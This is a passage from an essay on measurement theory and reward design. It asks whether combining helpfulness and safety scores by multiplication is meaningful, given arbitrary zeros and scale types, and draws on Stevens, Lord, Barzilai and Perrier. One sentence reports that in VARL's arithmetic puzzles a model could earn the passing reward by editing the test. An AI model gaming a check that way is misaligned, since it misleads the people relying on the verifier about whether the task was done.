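for every positive *a* and every *b*. Lazzati and colleagues state that *f* can then take at most three values and leave out the proof, which is short. If *J*₁ is greater than *J*₂, subtract *J*₂ from both returns and divide by *J*₁ − *J*₂. The pair becomes (1, 0), so *f*(*J*₁, *J*₂) = *f*(1, 0). If *J*₁ is smaller, subtracting *J*₁ and dividing by *J*₂ − *J*₁ gives (0, 1). If they are equal, subtracting *J*₁ gives (0, 0). The function therefore shows which return is higher and nothing else. It would give the same value to a loss of 0.01 and a loss of 2.

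Lazzati and colleagues keep the difference, because it is more common in the field and easier to analyse. Another option is to add a third return as a reference:

(best − expert)/(best − reference).

If the best of the three returns is higher than the reference, we can subtract the reference from each return and divide by the distance from the reference to the best. The reference becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, so any measure of the three returns that is unaffected by scale and shift can depend only on the expert's position between them, and therefore only on this quotient. The quotient is 1 minus the normalised game score, with the best possible player in place of the human.

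If the reference is someone who picks one of the three foods at random, the misfit is about 0.015 for the first reward and 1.5 for the second. Dividing the second reward by 1,000 no longer lowers its misfit, which stays at 1.5. But the reference has to be chosen carefully. If the menu had ten more soups worth −1 each, a random choice would be worse, and the first reward's misfit would fall from 0.015 to 0.006 even though the muffin and the cake hadn't changed.

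A researcher without a good reference can still use the order of the returns. The order is enough to compare two agents in one environment, but orders from several environments are hard to combine. Suppose agents P, Q and R finish in the order P, Q, R in one game, Q, R, P in a second and R, P, Q in a third. P beats Q in two of the three games, Q beats R in two, and R beats P in two, so a majority vote gives no consistent ranking.

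Alexander and Pedersen also compare agents by treating each environment as a vote for the agent with the higher return, whether the margin is 1 or 1,000. To rule out circular results, they require that if two sets of environments are each enough to decide a vote, the environments they share must be enough too. A finite set of games can meet their conditions only if one game decides every comparison, but with infinitely many environments, no single environment needs that control.

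## Does the test apply to numbers a designer simply chooses?

A designer could reject the test of meaningfulness altogether, on the grounds that a reward function written by hand doesn't describe anything. Celsius and Fahrenheit can describe the same thing because temperature exists before anyone puts numbers on it. But *h* × *s* is the objective only because the designer decided that a system should maximise it, so someone who adds 10 to every *h* has written a different objective rather than converted the same one to other units. If that's right, no change to the numbers is admissible, every score lies on an absolute scale, and no formula is ever meaningless.

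The social scientist Louis Guttman made a similar argument about statistics in 1977. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, quote his remark that "Permission is not required in data analysis". According to Guttman, an analyst needs a loss function, a formula for how bad each possible error is, and then uses whatever arithmetic is needed to minimize the loss. A reward function is a loss function with its sign reversed, so the argument also applies to rewards.

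Whether writing a reward function counts as measurement depends on the definition of measurement. Thomas (2019), in *Mathematization, Not Measurement*, quotes Stevens's definition, "the assignment of numerals to objects and events according to a rule." A reward function fits this definition. The objection requires the stricter view that numbers measure something only if they represent relations between things.

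### What does the designer claim?

The objection is right that the product *h* × *s* is well defined for any scores and that training can raise it. But designers adopt a formula because they think a higher value means a better answer, and they can be wrong. Whether they are right depends on what they want from the system and on whether that aim determines where the zero of each score lies.

If the designer would have been equally happy with a helpfulness form that ran from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, their aim gives no reason to prefer one form's product to the other's. But the two products rank the answers differently, so at most one ranking can match the aim. We can therefore treat a change to a stipulated score as admissible when all the designer's reasons for the score still hold after the change.

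Guttman's passage supports this reply. He complained that a mathematician who grants permission without asking about the loss function helps people "escape the reality of defining the research problem". A designer who multiplies two scores just because both lie between 0 and 1 has also skipped defining the problem.

Asking the designer about a trade-off can show whether their aim fixes the zero. Suppose an answer scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. If its helpfulness rose to 0.4, how far could its safety fall before the designer considered the change a loss? Under *h* × *s*, the limit is 0.3, because doubling one factor makes up for halving the other. If the designer says 0.4, their aim fits (*h* + 0.2) × *s* instead, since 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.4. The designer can check this with a second trade-off. If helpfulness rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the shifted formula lets safety fall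 from 0.6 to 0.36. This method assumes that the zero of safety is already right. A designer who can't answer such questions doesn't have an aim precise enough to choose between the formulas.

Suppes and Zinnes dismissed "the ratio is 2 in degrees Celsius" because no experiment could single out Celsius as the right scale. For a designer's own score, the trade-off questions are an experiment that could single out a scale. So naming the scale is a better defence for such a score than for temperature, but only if the answers single out the named scale.

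### Three kinds of reward term

The stipulation defence is most convincing for a bounded term that someone wrote by hand. The designers of the simulated walker evidently thought about where to put the zero, because they replaced the speed score *m* with (5*m* + 1)/6, which lets a robot earn some reward for standing still.

A range from 0 to 1 doesn't show that anyone deliberately chose what zero means. Suppose a grader rates helpfulness from 1 to 10. One programmer divides the rating by 10, and another subtracts 1 and divides by 9. Each then multiplies the result by a safety score. If one answer has a rating of 2 and a safety score of 0.9, and another has a rating of 4 and a safety score of 0.4, the first programmer gets 0.18 and 0.16, and the second gets 0.10 and 0.13. The two methods rank the answers in opposite orders, though neither programmer is likely to regard the rescaling as a decision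 about values.

A verifier gives 1 if an output passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. Multiplying by this number treats all failures as deserving the same reward, whatever the other factor is. If failures got −1 instead, training would favour failures that do worse on the second factor, as with other negative scores. Most designers could readily say they don't want this, so their aim fixes the zero. But a 1 may not mean what they hope. In the arithmetic puzzles used to test VARL, a model could earn a 1 by editing the test. Whether an output passed the check is on an absolute scale, but the designer cared about whether the model solved the puzzle.

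With the raw output of a reward model, the defence fails on its own terms, because nobody stipulated the level. Suppose the last step of the network computes

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w* · φ(*x*, *y*) + *b*,

where φ(*x*, *y*) is the network's internal description of the prompt and answer, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, in which *b* cancels. The comparisons therefore never move *b* from its initial value. Only regularisation can, for example a penalty that shrinks all the network's parameters towards zero. The part of the level that varies between prompts is also a by-product, of the starting weights and of how the network happened to learn the differences.

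A developer could add a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls their average towards 0. Zero would then mean something like "typical of the answers that annotators saw", although the model in training may soon produce answers of a different kind.

The developer can still define the reward as whatever this particular network outputs, and train on it. But suppose they retrain the network from another random start, and the new version predicts people's choices equally well. If the product now ranks two answers in the opposite order, the developer's aim doesn't determine which ranking is intended.

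### The dispute over "permissible" statistics

Statisticians and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether the type of a scale limits what we may calculate. Stevens thought it did. For nominal scales, whose numbers only label things, he allowed little more than counting cases and finding the most common value. He allowed medians and percentiles from ordinal scales upward, means and standard deviations from interval scales upward, and geometric means and coefficients of variation only for ratio scales. He reasoned that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so we should use only statistics that don't depend on such a choice. Most psychology students and researchers still learn these rules, according to Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*.

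The most famous attack on them is *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a two-page story. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) retells it in detail. A professor feels so guilty about averaging his students' test scores, which are only ordinal, that he retires early. The university gives him a vending machine full of cloth numbers to sell to its football teams. The freshmen complain that the sophomores are laughing at their low numbers. A statistician compares the freshmen's mean with the mean of all the numbers in the machine and finds that a mean this low is very unlikely to arise by chance. The professor protests that football numbers are only labels. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" and tells him to draw more samples. The professor draws many, and only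 two have a mean as low as the freshmen's, so he concludes that someone tampered with the machine.

The conclusion is sensible, but it seems to rest on a forbidden calculation. Zand Scholten and Borsboom answer that the conclusion is about the machine, because the professor asked whether it was biased towards low numbers. They argue that a machine's bias lies on an interval scale, so Stevens's rules allow the mean. The means carry no information about the players, whose numbers are only labels for telling them apart. If we gave every player a new, unique number, the players would be just as easy to tell apart, but the means would change.

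Velleman and Wilkinson side with Lord, but their best example supports nearly the same point. At a reception, guests received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest checked whether her number matched, which used 126 as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which used it as a count. The holder of ticket 56 concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which used only the order. The scale type therefore depends on the question we ask and on what else we know. Similarly, a helpfulness score may be good enough for ranking answers, but doubtful for averaging and unsupported for multiplying.

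Much of the dispute disappears if we distinguish calculating a number from using it to support a claim. Anyone can average football numbers, but the scale type matters when they use the average to make a claim about players or machines. Lord himself wrote in a 1954 follow-up that to reach an unambiguous conclusion, one that doesn't depend on the scale, about a merely ordinal property, researchers should use methods that rely only on order. Velleman and Wilkinson reject choosing a method by scale type in advance, but recommend checking afterwards whether the data could plausibly support the scale that a conclusion requires. Zand Scholten and Borsboom would stop calling statistical tests "admissible" and ask whether the inference is valid.

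Under this distinction, a reward designer has less freedom than a statistician, who can calculate a mean and conclude nothing from it. Training on a product makes answers with higher products more likely, so the developer is treating "higher product" as "better answer", even if they never say so.

### Approximate scales and tuned constants

The statistician John Tukey raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. Real instruments are slightly miscalibrated, so few measurements fit any scale type exactly. If we treated every imperfect interval scale as ordinal, we would discard most of the information it provides. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists often got fruitful results from taking means of ordinal data, which he said gave the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction".

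The same holds for zeros. In the earlier example with products of 0.30 and 0.27, the order reversed only if the zero of helpfulness should be more than 0.075 lower. A designer who knows the zero to within 0.05 doesn't strictly have a ratio scale, but can trust that comparison. Tukey's point doesn't help with raw reward-model scores, because the error in their zero could be any size.

A developer might also say that only the results matter. Van Brakel (2014) accepts a version of this in *Measurement and meaningfulness*, a reissue of a 1985 paper. If the sole purpose of a test is to predict exam results, we can judge it by how well it predicts them, without asking what it measures. Similarly, a developer could try several formulas and keep the one that produces the model people prefer. This is probably the best form of the stipulation defence, since it replaces a claim about the score with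 evidence about the system.

A constant chosen by testing works only while conditions stay the same. One of van Brakel's examples is an engineering formula for the energy needed to grind a material, d*U*/d*L* = *CLⁿ*, where *L* is the size of the pieces. Engineers fit both *C* and *n* for each material, and *C* has whatever units the equation needs. A tuned constant in a reward can compensate for an arbitrary zero in the same way. If a developer trains on (*h* + *b*) × *s* and chooses *b* by testing, then adding 10 to every helpfulness score lowers the best *b* by 10. But a single *b* can't compensate for a different shift on every prompt, and a new reward model would require a new search.

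### Invariance and meaningfulness

A constant like *b*, which changes along with the scale, raises a question about the definition of meaningfulness. In *Scales and Meaningfulness of Quantitative Laws*, Falmagne and Narens (1983) separate two ideas that the word can cover. The first is invariance, which a single formula has if its comparisons stay the same when we convert the numbers to another scale. The second applies to a family of formulas, one for each scale. Falmagne and Narens argue that it is also a kind of meaningfulness for all the formulas in the family to agree about the things measured.

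If we add 10 to every score *h* to get *h*′, then (*h*′ − 10) × *s* always equals the original *h* × *s*. The two formulas therefore form a meaningful family, although neither is invariant by itself under this change.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose *x* and *y* are two lengths, and the rule is to rank objects by *x* + *y* in metres but by *x* + 10*y* in decimetres. Each formula is invariant, because multiplying both lengths by the same factor never changes its ranking. But if two objects have lengths (3, 1) and (1, 2) in metres, the formula for metres gives 4 and 3, so the first object ranks higher. In decimetres the lengths are (30, 10) and (10, 20), and the formula for decimetres gives 130 and 210, so the second ranks higher. Two people who follow the rule correctly but use different units will therefore rank these objects differently.

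Falmagne and Narens regard the second idea as practically unavoidable in science, because laws whose content changed with the scale would create a "Tower of Babel". This idea also permits laws that invariance excludes, such as a ranking by (*a* + *k*₀)(*x* + *k*₁), where *k*₀ and *k*₁ have units. If we switch *a* from kilograms to grams, we must also multiply *k*₀ by 1,000. Keeney and Raiffa's formula, rewritten as (*u*₁ + 2)(*u*₂ + 2), has this form. Still, Falmagne and Narens say they would be uneasy about defining a scientific law by its meaningfulness, since they don't fully understand the role meaningfulness plays.

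A designer who publishes *h* × *s* therefore also needs a rule for how the formula changes when someone changes the form. An obvious rule is to subtract whatever number the new form gives to an answer that helps nobody. This works if people can recognise such an answer. A reward model's raw scores have no equivalent reference answer until the developer picks one.

### Does utility theory allow any arithmetic?

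Barzilai (2006), in *On the Mathematical Modelling of Measurement*, criticises measurement theory more radically than the statisticians, who thought it forbids too much. Barzilai thinks its standard models, including those of utility theory, justify almost nothing.

Barzilai argues that the purpose of measurement is to let us apply mathematics to the things we measure. A scale uses numbers to represent the structure of those things, so an operation on the numbers is informative only if it reflects an operation on the things. Addition and multiplication are separate operations. (Multiplying by 3 is repeated addition, but multiplying by √2 isn't.) To use both, we need what Barzilai calls a two-button calculator, which requires the things themselves to have two operations. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, they have only one, which is mixing two lotteries. On this argument, the theory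 doesn't justify either adding or multiplying utilities.

Barzilai argues that being able to replace *u* with *au* + *b* doesn't show that the theory includes addition and multiplication, because this replaces one whole scale with another, which is different from combining two values on the same scale. He gives the example of the integers under addition. Reversing the sign of every integer preserves all the facts about addition, and we can describe the reversal as multiplying by −1, even though the system itself has only addition and no multiplication.

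His own proposal is less radical. He models any property without an established absolute zero, which he says includes every psychological variable, as a line with no origin (a one-dimensional affine space). We can't divide one point on this line by another, but we can subtract points and divide one difference by another. The test of meaningfulness permits the same ratios of differences for utilities. The disagreement is about whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are enough to justify these ratios.

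The following replies on behalf of the standard theory are our own, but they use published results that their authors developed for other purposes.

A ratio doesn't require a second operation on the things being measured, beyond combining them. Van Brakel describes how to compare an object's mass with a standard by making copies of both. If 100 copies of the object outweigh 141 copies of the standard but not 142, the object is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as heavy as the standard. More copies narrow the range. Barzilai is right that multiplying by √2 isn't repeated addition, but the claim that one object is √2 times as heavy as another needs only an unlimited supply of such comparisons.

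We can answer the question similarly for utilities by using mixtures. In their analysis of Lord's machines, Zand Scholten and Borsboom combine two machines by drawing from each in turn, so that the bias of the combination is the average of the two. They adapt a theorem from the 1971 book *Foundations of Measurement*, which shows that this operation alone, under suitable conditions, yields an interval scale, on which ratios of differences are meaningful. Suppose we mix A equally with C, then mix the result equally with A. The final mixture is a quarter of the way from A to C. If B is exactly as good as that mixture, then (C − B)/(B − A) is 3. Lotteries with equal chances work in the same way.

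A defender can also reject the demand for a matching operation. In Diez's general form of the representation theorem, several numerical relations may combine to express one empirical fact. A lottery that gives C with probability *p* and A otherwise corresponds to *pu*(C) + (1 − *p*)*u*(A), which uses both addition and multiplication. If this expression always ranks lotteries correctly, it isn't clear why each operation in it should need its own counterpart.

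These replies defend averaging utilities and taking ratios of their differences, but not multiplying two utilities. Barzilai's model doesn't support that either, since it has no rule for multiplying one difference by another.

### Scores without a proven scale type

Perrier's outline of a measurement theory for AI would require people to state such assumptions. Anyone who makes a claim based on a measurement would declare the things measured and their relations, the number system, the map between the things and the numbers, and the transformations that preserve the claim's meaning. For a product of raw reward-model scores, those transformations would have to include a separate shift for each prompt, and readers could see that the ranking depends on those shifts.

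Perrier classifies some AI measurements by scale type. Leaderboard position is ordinal, and energy use and training time are on ratio scales. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer ability from answers to test questions. For most attributes, Perrier treats finding the right scale type as an open problem. Systems may not even have a single ordering, since one can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

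Perrier also wants to use statistical models to infer hidden attributes, because axioms alone may be too rigid for such complex systems. Such a model produces numbers even if its assumptions are false. As we saw, the Bradley-Terry model still gives scores when no set of scores is consistent with people's choices. A good fit is some evidence for a scale type but doesn't prove it.

Perrier also suggests conjoint measurement, which Luce and Suppes illustrated with the size and delay of a reward. This method could give a designer a legitimate product. If people's choices among whole answers give additive scores *a* for helpfulness and *c* for safety, exp(*a*) × exp(*c*) ranks the answers in the same order as *a* + *c* under every change of scale that the method allows. The factors would come from people's trade-offs rather than numbers on a form. But someone would first have to check that the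 choices satisfy the method's conditions, and Perrier's outline doesn't report such a check.

Few designers will have a proof of this kind. Zand Scholten and Borsboom face the same difficulty in psychology, and they say that insisting on certainty about scale types would stop research altogether. They ask researchers to commit to a scale type, give plausible arguments for it, and use statistics whose conclusions don't depend on the remaining arbitrary choices. A designer who assumes that a helpfulness score has a meaningful zero could argue for that assumption by describing an answer that would score 0 and explaining why that answer's safety should make no difference.
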